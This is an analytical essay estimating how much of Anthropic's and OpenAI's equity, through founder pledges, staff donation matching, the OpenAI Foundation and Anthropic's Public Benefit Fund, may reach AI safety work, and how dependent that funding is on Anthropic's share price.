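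Tallinn's case is more encouraging, though the exact size of his stake does not appear to be public. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026), Shapira, an evaluator in the fund's 2026 round, called him one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. If he owned 1% of the company, his stake would have been worth about $17 billion at the first-day close. The $34 million he gave through the fund in 2026 would be 0.2% of that, or about 0.4% if he gave as much again elsewhere.

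Tallinn has given every year since 2020 and could give far more once he can sell his Anthropic shares. But his pledge has expired, and it never covered those shares. Moskovitz's $500 million stake is more dependable because it is held by a nonprofit, a transfer that Forbes India's *Change agents* dates to early 2025. Other donors couldn't rely on Tallinn's shares to the same degree unless he made a similar commitment.

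## Anthropic's co-founders and staff

The people who work at Anthropic own far more of it than Moskovitz and Tallinn, who bought their shares. Co-founders and staff own about a third of the company by one rough estimate, and many have promised to give part of their stake away. Most of these promises are in shares, so their value changes with the share price, which has moved a great deal in a short time.

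### The share price since the listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above its proposed range. It sold 980 million of them, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the price first fell below $83 on 24 November and touched $73.85 a day later. On 4 December the shares closed at $126.00, the latest price in *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article from the German investment site AktienCheck.

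The press values Anthropic in two ways, which makes its rise since the listing look smaller than it was. The $1.5 trillion usually quoted for the listing is fully diluted, while the $1.66 trillion that AktienCheck gives for 4 December counts only the roughly 13.2 billion existing shares. Fully diluted, Anthropic was worth about $2.3 trillion that day. International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range* reported a similar gap before the sale, when a price of $78 a share valued the company at about $1 trillion on existing shares and $1.405 trillion fully diluted.

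Anthropic's share price depends on more than the progress of AI. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said it would delay training its next large model by six weeks for safety reasons, and the shares rose 15.9%. AktienCheck mentions other causes that day, including Anthropic's entry into the MSCI world indexes, which forces index funds to buy. On 4 December a report that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets pushed down most AI shares, but Anthropic's rose to a record, apparently because investors thought it would gain from its rival's trouble. So a donor with a fortune in Anthropic is betting on which company wins as well as how fast AI advances.

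### What the co-founders have promised

Anthropic's seven co-founders are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Dario Amodei set out their 80% pledge in a January 2026 essay. Anthropic repeated it in its SEC registration document before the listing, but called the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and said they were not legally binding. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom.

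The size of the pledge is easier to check. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder's shares on 30 September, using the amended prospectus. Each had between 241 million and 245 million, including some options, for a total of 1.70 billion. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) gives a total of 1.69 billion, from the first version of the filing. On either count, 80% is about 1.35 billion shares. At $83 each, they are worth $112 billion, the figure the press reported.

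The table shows how much the price matters. The first row uses the price from Anthropic's last private funding round, in May 2026. The columns for staff pledges and the company's match use share counts worked out in the next part of this section.

| Share price | Founders' pledge | Staff pledges | Company match |
|---|---|---|---|
| $58.90 (May 2026 funding round) | $80 billion | $14 billion | $33 billion |
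| $83.00 (listing, 18 November) | $112 billion | $20 billion | $46 billion |
| $73.85 (lowest point, 25 November) | $100 billion | $18 billion | $41 billion |
| $126.00 (close, 4 December) | $170 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion |

The paper value of the founders' pledge rose by about $70 billion between 25 November and 4 December. This did not change any grants, because the founders could not yet sell most of their shares and can withdraw the pledge.

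Anthropic's founders can sell or give away most of their shares without losing control of the company, a risk that often leads other rich founders to keep theirs. The seven founders vote through a separate company, Founder LLC, whose single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A founder stays in Founder LLC by keeping 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing, so, as Sataua points out, they could give away 98% of their stake and still help decide how the special share is voted.

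Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told KSL that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects the sense of danger around AI to make these donors give more urgently. Adam Nash also expects them to give quickly, but his company, Daffy, manages charitable accounts for Anthropic employees and would gain if they did.

It is even harder to guess how much of the founders' money will go to AI safety. Amodei justified the pledge mainly by the danger of extreme inequality, and wrote of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". That suggests the founders may fund help for workers or the poor at least as much as safety research. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that at least one co-founder will soon donate to a savings programme for children. On the other hand, the co-founders started Anthropic because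 they thought AI was dangerous.

### What the staff have pledged

Staff have a stronger reason to commit themselves early, because Anthropic adds to what they give. When an employee donates vested shares (shares they fully own) to charity under its donation plan, the company matches the gift with non-voting shares. It gives three shares for each one donated by longer-serving staff, and one for each donated by newer staff. The lower rate applies to job offers dated 17 May 2024 or later, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026). An early employee who donates $1 million in shares therefore sends $4 million to charity, while one who sells the shares and donates the cash sends at most $1 million.

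About half of the staff take part, according to Canelakes. She cites a TechCrunch estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which would bring about $53 billion in matching gifts at $95 a share. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, so the pledges average close to $9 million per participant, though the average for early staff must be much higher.

At $95 each, $53 billion is about 558 million matching shares. To work back to the staff's own pledges, one needs to know how many of these match early staff at three to one. The two totals fit together if early staff account for about 85%:

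- 558 million × 85% ÷ 3 = 158 million shares pledged by early staff
- 558 million × 15% = 84 million shares pledged by later staff
- 242 million in all × $95 = $23 billion

The estimate of staff pledges depends heavily on the split between the two match rates. If the whole match of 558 million shares were at three to one, staff pledges would be worth only $18 billion. If half were at each rate, they would be worth $35 billion. The match would be the same size either way, so the total for charity varies less, from about $71 billion to $88 billion.

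Anthropic staff must have given between 9 million and 28 million shares in August 2026, depending on the mix of early and later staff. That would be 4% to 12% of the 242 million, if the pledge estimate includes those gifts. The range is based on the company's match, for which Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense in the third quarter and issued about 28 million new shares in October.

Many employees give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor later recommends grants. The donor cannot take the gift back, so it is far more dependable than the founders' pledge. But the accounts have no annual payout requirement, so the money can sit there for years before it is granted. It is also somewhat unclear how firm the employees' pledges were before the shares were transferred. One participant in an online discussion thought they were legally binding because the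 shares were already in the accounts, but according to a later post, from spring 2026, only about 1% had been transferred.

### When they can sell

Anthropic's existing shareholders agreed to a lock-up, a period after the listing in which they may not sell their shares, and it ends in stages. The table draws on two articles. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* follows the prospectus issued before the final price was set. Another AktienCheck article, also headed *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), provides the calendar dates and slightly later share counts.

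| Date | Most shares that become free to sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million |
| Four dates from 15 December 2026 to 2 February 2027 | 1.3 billion |
| Second trading day after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion |
| Five dates in the ten weeks after those results | 2.4 billion |
| Second trading day after the first-quarter 2027 results, or 17 May 2027 if earlier | 3.0 billion |
| Four dates in the eleven weeks after those results | 1.8 billion |
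| Six dates after the second-quarter 2027 results | 3.1 billion |
| Second trading day after the third-quarter 2027 results, or 18 November 2027 if earlier | 1.9 billion |

These are upper limits, and nobody has to sell. They add up to more than 15 billion shares, but only about 12 billion existing shares stayed outside the listing. So either some shares are counted at more than one step, or the limits include awards that staff have not yet received.

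The founders must wait longest to transfer their shares. They may transfer up to 29% after the first-quarter results, or on 17 May 2027 at the latest, and the rest only at the final step. The 29% comes to about 490 million shares, worth $62 billion at the price of 4 December, which is little more than a third of what they have pledged. Their one earlier opportunity was the listing itself, in which Dario Amodei sold 3.4 million shares, or 1.4% of his holding, for about $280 million.

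Investors who own more than 0.5% of the company, fully diluted, also face restrictions for up to a year, though some lift earlier. Tallinn is probably one of them, if he is as large a shareholder as Shapira says. The cash shortage that has limited his grants would then ease only gradually during 2027.

Staff can sell sooner but must plan ahead. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results, early in 2027. After that, most must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. They can set up these plans only during a five-day period around each quarter's results, and many must then wait 60 days before the first sale. Financial Express includes current staff among the holders who benefit from the December to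 February releases, which Mint doesn't mention, so the two accounts are not fully consistent.

If an employee decided just after one of these five-day periods that AI was moving dangerously fast and safety groups needed money at once, she might have to wait almost three months for the next period and another two months to sell. That could be a long time in the fast world. These rules cover sales, but many employees can't give away most of their shares before the spring either.

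Some staff may not want to sell their shares. In April 2026 Anthropic arranged for investors to buy shares from staff at $25.91 each, adjusted for the later ten-for-one split, but the buyers could not get as many as they wanted because many employees preferred to keep theirs. By one account staff sold about $5 billion of shares, with a limit of $10 million a person. Protos names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the sellers, along with Daniela's husband Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy.

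Those who kept their shares have done very well, since by 4 December the price was almost five times higher. But their wealth, including whatever they plan to give, stayed in one company. According to the same source, the staff's charitable accounts were allowed to sell only $250 million between them and would have sold more without the limit. If so, employees were readier to diversify the money they had already set aside for charity than the money they still owned. That would be good for groups that hope to receive the charitable money, though the claim rests on one person's partly private information.

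If the charities had sold everything in April, they would have missed most of the later gains, though nobody could have known that in advance. The rise doesn't prove that holding was wise, since buyers at the opening price had lost a third of their money by the week of 25 November.

### How much may reach AI safety

A 2026 post in an online forum estimated that the owners of about 7% of Anthropic would spend that part of the company well on AI safety. Its writer described the numbers as quick guesses and told readers not to defer to them. They are still the most explicit attempt to go from who owns Anthropic to what safety work will receive, and other donors can replace any number they disagree with. The calculation has three parts:

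- Founders own 10% of the company and will spend 17% of that well on AI safety, which gives 1.7%.
- Staff own about 25% and will donate 14% of that well, which gives 3.5%.
- Outside investors own about 65%. Safety-minded philanthropists hold 5% of this, and will donate 70% of what they hold well, which gives 2.3%.

The sum is 7.5%, which the writer rounded down to 7%. Anthropic had about 16.9 billion fully diluted shares in June 2026, so 7% is nearly 1.2 billion shares. Those shares would have been worth $98 billion at the listing price and about $150 billion on 4 December. The guess in an earlier post, from the spring, was 10%, for a somewhat wider set of causes.

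The first ownership figure is right, since the founders' 1.70 billion shares are almost exactly 10% of 16.9 billion. The 17% assumes that they keep their whole pledge and that about a fifth of it goes to good safety work. A fifth seems a little optimistic given Amodei's emphasis on inequality, but I know of no better figure. If the founders gave only half of what they pledged, divided the same way, their part would fall from 1.7% to about 0.9%.

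The staff figure looks much too high. The writer assumed that staff had pledged 65% of their shares, which would be about 16% of the company. But the pledges and matching gifts in TechCrunch's estimate total 800 million shares, or 4.7% of the company, and more than two-thirds of those shares come from the match. If staff own $232 billion in shares, as NPR estimates, they have pledged only about a tenth of what they own.

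The writer's two percentages, 65% pledged and 14% donated well, imply that a little over a fifth of pledged shares will fund good safety work. Applied to the 4.7%, that gives about 1% instead of 3.5%. Staff may also give shares they never pledged, especially those who have become much richer than they expected. But they would lose nothing by asking for the match first, if the plan still allows it, so large gifts outside the plan seem unlikely.

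For the investors' figure to be right, safety-minded philanthropists must own 3.3% of Anthropic, or about 560 million shares. Moskovitz's part of this may be smaller than the range given earlier. The $500 million stake that he and Tuna moved into a nonprofit may have been all they had. KSL reports that a spokesperson told *The New York Times* they had transferred "their Anthropic stake". At the $5.61 a share that investors paid in March 2025, $500 million would be 89 million shares, or about 0.5% of the company. Those shares would have been worth $7.4 billion at the listing price and $11 billion on 4 December.

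If that is right, Tallinn and others would need to own another 2.8% for the estimate to be correct. They might, because the earliest investors paid only 26 cents a share in 2021 and a modest sum could buy a large stake. But if Moskovitz owns 0.5% and Tallinn owns 1%, the illustrative figure used earlier, the investors' part falls from 2.3% to about 1%.

| Holders | The 2026 estimate | After these checks |
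|---|---|---|
| Founders | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Staff, with the match | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Outside investors | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Total | 7.5% | 3.7% |

The checks halve the estimate to about 630 million shares, worth $52 billion at the listing price and $79 billion on 4 December. If the founders also gave only half of what they promised, the total would be just under 3%.

Some people have expected far less. In an online discussion when *Forbes* valued each founder's stake at $3.7 billion, one sceptic guessed that Anthropic's employees would donate between $250 million and $1 billion in total, to all causes. He argued that almost nobody gives away half of their income, and that even people who choose high-paying jobs to donate typically give about 5%. He also argued that most of the shares belonged to senior people, who he thought would be more selfish than average.

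Others replied that the match gave staff an unusually strong reason to pledge, and that the founders had already promised 80%. They also thought early and senior staff were more likely to be generous, because many had links to effective altruism and because extra money does less for someone who is already rich.

At the listing price, each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion, more than five times its value at the time of that discussion. Scaling the sceptic's range in proportion gives roughly $1.4 billion to $5.5 billion. The August 2026 gifts and their match alone were worth between $2.7 billion and $4 billion, so the sceptic was almost certainly wrong about how much staff would set aside for charity.

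He may still be right about how much reaches working charities in time to matter. One person who disagreed with him worried that busy employees would put off their decisions until it was too late, and billionaires who promise large sums often give them slowly. The August gifts and the pledges don't settle this, because they show only that shares have gone into charitable accounts.

Another sceptic accepts that the money will come but expects most of it to fund uncontroversial research that AI companies would do anyway. This disagreement about which causes shareholders favour affects the estimate, which includes only money spent "well". A donor with broader standards would count more of Anthropic's money as safety funding, and would also find more of the projects she favours already paid for.

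The source of the 7% estimate put all philanthropic giving to AI safety nonprofits in 2026 at about $1.6 billion, $1.2 billion of it through Coefficient. If the owners of the 630 million shares gave away 5% a year, the minimum for a private foundation, they would provide about $2.6 billion a year at the listing price and $4 billion at the price of 4 December. These sums overlap with the $1.6 billion because they include money from Moskovitz and Tallinn that already reaches the field. Nearly half of the projected giving depends on seven people who may change their minds, and most of their shares stay locked until late 2027.

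## The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's founders and staff choose how much to give and to whom, but two other large blocks of shares belong to organisations. The OpenAI Foundation owns more than a fifth of OpenAI, and in October 2026 Anthropic set aside 5% of its own shares for a new Public Benefit Fund. At the latest prices, the two hold shares worth about $380 billion, nearly five times the $79 billion of Anthropic shares that seemed likely to pay for good safety work. Neither organisation exists mainly to fund AI safety, but even a small part of this money could matter to the field.

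### What the OpenAI Foundation owns

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later created a business to raise money from investors. When the two reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the business. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, valued those shares at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025).

Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a *New York Times* report on the foundation's tax return, gives slightly later values of $140.2 billion for the shares and $26.8 billion for rights to further shares, as of 31 December 2025. The foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and ended it as the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

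A current value takes some working out. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), investors had paid OpenAI about $11 billion for new shares by 6 November 2026. At that valuation 26% of the company would be worth $325 billion. But OpenAI has sold a lot of new shares since the reorganisation, which has diluted the foundation's stake:

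- In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. The new investors got about 14% of the company, so the foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%.
- The $11 billion in November bought a little under 1%, which left the foundation with about 22.1%.
- 22.1% × $1.25 trillion = $276 billion

The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because OpenAI also pays its staff in shares. The price may also be out of date. OpenAI had first hoped to raise at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, but settled for less after sounding out investors. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) appeared in early December alongside news that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, well short of its plans. OpenAI has delayed its stock-market listing, so there is no daily share price to show how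 investors reacted.

The $276 billion leaves out the foundation's rights to further shares. Taylor said only that the foundation would get additional ownership once the company reaches a valuation milestone. The terms OpenAI published at the time require the share price to have risen more than tenfold after 15 years, so the foundation would receive nothing before 2040. The share price has roughly doubled since the reorganisation and would have to rise about fivefold again. The rights could eventually be worth a great deal, but they are little use to a safety group that needs money in a scenario where AI advances quickly.

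### Who controls the foundation, and what it has given

The foundation controls OpenAI, and OpenAI shares are nearly all it owns. *Is OpenAI’s new foundation a $180 billion distraction?* describes two jobs for the foundation, giving money away and acting as a moral compass for the company, especially on safety and security. These jobs can conflict. If the foundation stopped OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model and the company lost a tenth of its value, the foundation would lose about $28 billion, more than it has promised to give away so far. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its training delay, but the foundation's directors can't count on a cautious decision having that effect.

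The two organisations also share people. Taylor chairs the company's board and has set out the foundation's spending plans. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the foundation's new leadership included Wojciech Zaremba, one of the few OpenAI co-founders still working for the company. Advocates for other nonprofits told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the arrangement could have effects far beyond OpenAI, because the country's largest nonprofit may set the pattern for a new kind of corporate philanthropy.

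The foundation's largest promise is $25 billion for health research and what it calls AI resilience, meaning ways to reduce AI's risks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the foundation had not said how quickly it would spend the money.

Its grants so far have been tiny by comparison. It awarded the $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits in December 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) gives technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy as examples of their work, none of which is AI safety. According to Inside Philanthropy (2026), the foundation added $9.5 million in June 2026, completing a $50 million programme OpenAI had promised the previous July, and planned another $50 million for later in the year.

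Taylor has also spoken of spending $1 billion in 2026 on life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programmes. That is about 0.4% of what the foundation's shares are now worth.

No law requires the OpenAI Foundation to give money away faster. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why the foundation still counts as a public charity, which exempts it from the 5% payout rule that binds Good Ventures. That rule would have required it to pay out about $7 billion a year, based on the $140.2 billion of shares in the tax return.

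AI resilience is the only one of the four areas that clearly overlaps with safety. If the foundation divided the $1 billion equally, resilience would get $250 million, about a sixth of the estimated $1.6 billion in philanthropic spending on AI safety nonprofits in 2026. It is unclear how much of that would go to preventing serious harm from advanced AI, since "resilience" could also cover things like protecting schools from chatbot cheating. The $25 billion could matter more. If it were spent over ten years with half for resilience, both of which are guesses, it would supply $1.25 billion a year, not much less than the $1.6 billion estimate.

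### What Anthropic's fund is

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026, a month before its listing. Canelakes reports that the company contributed 846.8 million shares, 5% of its fully diluted total at the end of June. The shares are about 4.7% of the larger total after the listing and were worth $107 billion at the 4 December price.

Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that, according to the company, the fund, the founders' pledge and the staff donation programme together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public purposes. The share counts for the three add up to about 18%, which is close to the company's figure.

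The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, whereas Anthropic owns its fund, which is a limited liability company and not a charity. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that Anthropic chose this form for flexibility, so that it could pay groups of people directly as well as nonprofits. The form also gives a weaker guarantee of how the fund's assets will be used. A charity has to use its assets for charitable purposes, but a company can generally change what an ordinary subsidiary does unless it has bound itself not to. When Canelakes wrote on 23 November, Anthropic had not yet published the details of the fund's governance.

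Anthropic has not said who will manage the fund either. Until it does, the best guide is who controls Anthropic's board, which decides whether the fund gets more shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that shareholders elect three of the board's seven directors, in a vote where the founders' special share outweighs everyone else's. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with up to five trustees, elects the other four. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the listing, describes the trustees as people with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They choose their own successors.

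On paper, people who don't profit from Anthropic's shares choose most of its directors, which gives some protection against the company using the fund for its own advantage. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The fund holds Class N shares, according to *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026), a less reliable source than the company's own documents. These shares have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no general vote. They usually turn into voting shares when the owner sells them to an outsider, so the fund should be able to sell them at about the normal price.

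Press accounts disagree about whether the fund has made its first commitment. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, relaying TechCrunch, calls $200 million for studying AI's effects on workers the fund's first announced commitment. But Anthropic described that money as already promised when it launched the fund, and added that "given the pace of AI progress, bolder approaches may be needed", according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. So the $200 million looks like an earlier company programme and an example of what the fund might build on. Even if the fund does pay it, it is less than 0.3% of what the fund's shares were worth at the listing.

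### The rule that adds more shares

Anthropic's board may give the fund another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. As of October, Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline. After the listing, TechCrunch reported that it was the listing price of $83, which would put the first trigger at $124.50. That figure is plausible but unconfirmed. Canelakes repeats TechCrunch's report and adds that Anthropic planned to disclose the valuation milestones in the coming months.

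The first trigger may already have been met, because Anthropic's shares closed at $126.00 on 4 December, above the $124.50 needed. Whether that close counts depends on details such as whether the price must stay above the trigger for some time, and whether the test uses the share price or the value of the whole company, which rises whenever Anthropic sells new shares. The second trigger is also uncertain. It would be $166 if each step is half of the original $83, and $186.75 if each step is half of the previous trigger. Even if a trigger is met, the board can decline to add anything.

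The table shows what one trigger would do if the baseline is $83. It uses a fully diluted total of 18 billion shares, so 2% is 360 million new shares.

| | Shares in the fund | Share price | Value of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the listing | 846.8 million | $83.00 | $70 billion |
| Price up 50%, before any new shares | 846.8 million | $124.50 | $105 billion |
| After the board adds 2% | 1,206.8 million | $122.06 | $147 billion |

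The share price falls slightly in the last row because the same company is divided into 18.36 billion shares instead of 18 billion. The company's value has risen by 50%, but the fund's has risen by 110%.

When the share price rises enough to reach a trigger, the fund gains from both the higher price and the extra shares, while an ordinary shareholder gains only from the higher price. Each further trigger would repeat the effect, and Business Today found no stated ceiling. Anthropic has announced nothing that would take the shares back if the price fell again. If the price returned to $83 after one trigger, the fund's stake would be worth about $100 billion, not $70 billion.

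The OpenAI Foundation has something similar in its rights to further shares, but it is much more remote. Those rights depend on a tenfold rise over many years, while Anthropic's first step may be only weeks away. But the foundation owns its rights, whereas the fund has only the prospect of a favourable board decision.

### Who pays for the new shares

The new shares reduce the value of everyone else's Anthropic shares, including those of other donors. In the example, the other holders' shares rise by 47% instead of 50%. A donor who bought $1 million of shares at $83 would have $1.5 million at the trigger price and lose about $29,000 of it to the new issue. Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* likewise describes the company's other charitable share gifts as a cost to its investors.

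Anthropic owns the fund, so no value leaves the company until the fund sells or gives away its shares. The other shareholders bear the cost when that happens. Investors who expect it will pay a little less for the shares beforehand, in which case the price may hardly move when the board acts.

Whether a trigger would help AI safety as a whole depends on whether the fund would spend the money better than the people who lose it. One trigger would take about $1.5 billion in value from the 630 million shares that seemed likely to go to good safety work, and would give the fund new shares worth about $44 billion. Safety work would therefore gain only if the fund spent more than 3.5% of the new shares on it. That is a small fraction, but it is not obvious that the fund will spend that much on safety.

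### How much of it is safety money

Anthropic's statements suggest that the fund is not meant for safety research. Business Today reports that the company keeps its work on AI safety, and on understanding how its models reach their answers, inside the business because it sees commercial value as well as public benefit in that work. It wants the fund to support other things, and has given as examples large donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular populations and help for workers.

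Anthropic has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political contributions, which excludes part of the policy work that AI safety donors pay for. The $40 million it gave in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for safeguards on AI, came from outside the fund. Some safety groups might also turn down the fund's money, because an organisation that tests Anthropic's models or criticises the company would find it hard to seem independent while depending on a grant from a body that Anthropic owns.

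For now it makes sense to count none of the fund as safety money. But if the fund takes on inequality, which is Dario Amodei's main reason for the founders' pledge, he and the other founders may feel freer to spend their own money on safety. They may equally conclude that the company is already doing enough for the public, and give less.

The OpenAI Foundation has a better claim, because reducing the risks of AI is one of its stated purposes. A fair estimate would count what it spends on preventing serious harm from advanced AI, probably between nothing and $250 million for 2026, rather than its $276 billion stake in OpenAI. That spending depends far more on its directors' plans than on OpenAI's share price, so the foundation might make no extra safety grants even if OpenAI doubled in value next year.

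Either body could become much more important to safety funding with a single announcement. If each spent 5% of its current shares on safety, together they would provide $19 billion, about a quarter of the value of all the Anthropic shares that now seem likely to fund good safety work. One more donor can't rely on that money, but she should expect it to be larger if AI companies do well. In that case, Anthropic's fund in particular would grow faster than the share price.

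## Is the field as a whole already hedged?

AI safety donors are hedged as a group only if their money grows when AI advances, goes to safety work, and arrives while it can still help. The total amount is uncertain because most of it is in Anthropic shares that their owners can't yet sell.

### What the pools add up to

The table uses the closing price of $126.00 on 4 December 2026 for Anthropic shares, and the latest known value for everything else. The safety percentages are guesses. For the founders, the low figure assumes they give half of what they pledged and 10% of that goes to safety. The high figure assumes they give all of it and 30% goes to safety.

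| Pool | What it holds | Value | Likely to go to safety | Earliest it can be spent | How firm the commitment is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | 1.35 billion Anthropic shares | $170 billion | 5–30% ($9–51 billion) | About a third by May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | Voluntary and revocable |
| Anthropic staff pledges and company match | 800 million Anthropic shares | $101 billion | 10–30% ($10–30 billion) | Mostly from spring 2027 | Irrevocable once in a charitable account |
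| Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake | About 89 million Anthropic shares | $11 billion | 25–70% ($3–8 billion) | Between December 2026 and November 2027 | In a nonprofit, with no stated cause |
| Tallinn's Anthropic stake | 169 million Anthropic shares, if he owns 1% | $21 billion | 20–80% ($4–17 billion) | During 2027 | No current pledge |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's other wealth | Mixed, including chip companies | $20 billion (November 2025) | 10–30% ($2–6 billion) | Now | About half in a foundation |
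| OpenAI Foundation | About 22% of OpenAI | $276 billion | 0–5% ($0–14 billion) | Now, though OpenAI is unlisted | A charity, with $25 billion promised for health and AI resilience |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 847 million Anthropic shares | $107 billion | 0–5% ($0–5 billion) | Not announced | Owned by Anthropic |
| **Total** | | **$706 billion** | **4–19% ($28–131 billion)** | | |

The table leaves out AI-focused hedge funds, which don't have to name their investors. Good Ventures paid Value Aligned Research Advisors $1.6 million in the year to June 2023. At a fee of 1%, that would mean the firm managed about $160 million for it, or more if the fee was lower. One enthusiast claimed online in 2026 that the firm's fund and one run by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had recently grown about fivefold a year. A reader replied that Value Aligned did not seem to have come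 close to that, and that neither fund could keep up such returns with more money. Even a few billion dollars of safety money in such funds would matter less than the uncertainty about the founders alone.

The $28 billion to $131 billion compares with the $1.6 billion that a forum writer estimated philanthropists would give to AI safety nonprofits in 2026. The writer thought giving was growing about 60% a year. Manifund (2025), a nonprofit that mainly funds AI safety projects, had put spending at $100 million to $500 million a year. Growth of 60% would raise the top of that range only to $800 million, so either giving grew faster in 2026 or the two estimates count different things.

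If giving kept growing 1.6-fold a year and the investments earned nothing, the low total would run out in 2031 and the high one in 2034. The forum writer was much more optimistic, estimating that about $7 billion in today's money would pay for safety nonprofits until AI far surpasses human abilities. That figure assumes donors' investments double every year. If the investments grew only as fast as giving, ten years of grants would cost about $15 billion in today's money. At a return of 10% a year, they would cost about $166 billion, more than the high total. Money looks plentiful partly because the writer assumed the AI boom will continue.

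The writer also expected the total ever available for AI safety philanthropy to exceed $100 billion in today's money. The writer expected 7% of Anthropic to fund good safety work, a share worth about $70 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. The valuation has since more than doubled, but under the lower estimate of 3.7%, the share is now worth only slightly more, at $79 billion.

Donors may not get the price of 4 December when they sell. According to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026), up to 303 million shares become free to sell on 15 December. They were worth $38 billion at the 4 December price. *Anthropic Aktie* cites a JPMorgan estimate that index funds would have to buy $12.7 billion of the shares, a third of that amount, if Anthropic joined the Nasdaq 100. The price rise between 25 November and 4 December alone added about $33 billion,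 or twenty years of giving at the 2026 rate, to the value of the shares likely to fund good safety work, but the danger from AI can't have changed that much in nine days.

### Exposure to AI and exposure to Anthropic

Anthropic shares make up 93% of the low total and 85% of the high one. So the field's money will grow with AI progress only if Anthropic keeps up, and Anthropic could fall behind even if AI advances quickly.

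The next table shows how much this matters. It starts from $89 billion of safety money: the $79 billion of Anthropic shares, $6 billion of the OpenAI Foundation's stake (about 2%), and $4 billion of Moskovitz and Tuna's other wealth (a fifth). The changes in value are only illustrations.

| World | Anthropic shares | OpenAI shares | Other wealth | Field's safety money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances and Anthropic leads | × 3 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 | $252 billion |
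| AI advances and OpenAI leads | × 0.5 | × 3 | × 1.5 | $64 billion |
| AI advances and another lab leads | × 0.5 | × 0.5 | × 1.5 | $49 billion |
| AI disappoints | × 0.2 | × 0.2 | × 0.7 | $20 billion |

The funding ratio is how many times as much money the field has in the fast world as in the slow one. It is about thirteen if Anthropic leads, but only two or three if another lab does. In a fast world led by another lab, the field would have less money than it has today. That world could also be the most dangerous, if the leading lab took fewer precautions than Anthropic.

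The gap would be smaller if Anthropic could do well in second place. If its shares doubled while OpenAI's tripled, the field would have $182 billion. There is some evidence that the market is growing fast enough to make several companies richer at once. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), from the same German site, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while press estimates had OpenAI's growing by about 49% to $10 billion.

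But Anthropic has also promised to buy about $895 billion of computing power, equal to thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It lost $23.3 billion in that quarter. If a rival took its customers, Anthropic would still owe the money for computing power, so its shares could fall much further than its sales.

Anthropic's share price has already diverged from the rest of the industry's. When Anthropic rose by 4.1% on news that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets, the chip companies Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD fell by around 8%.

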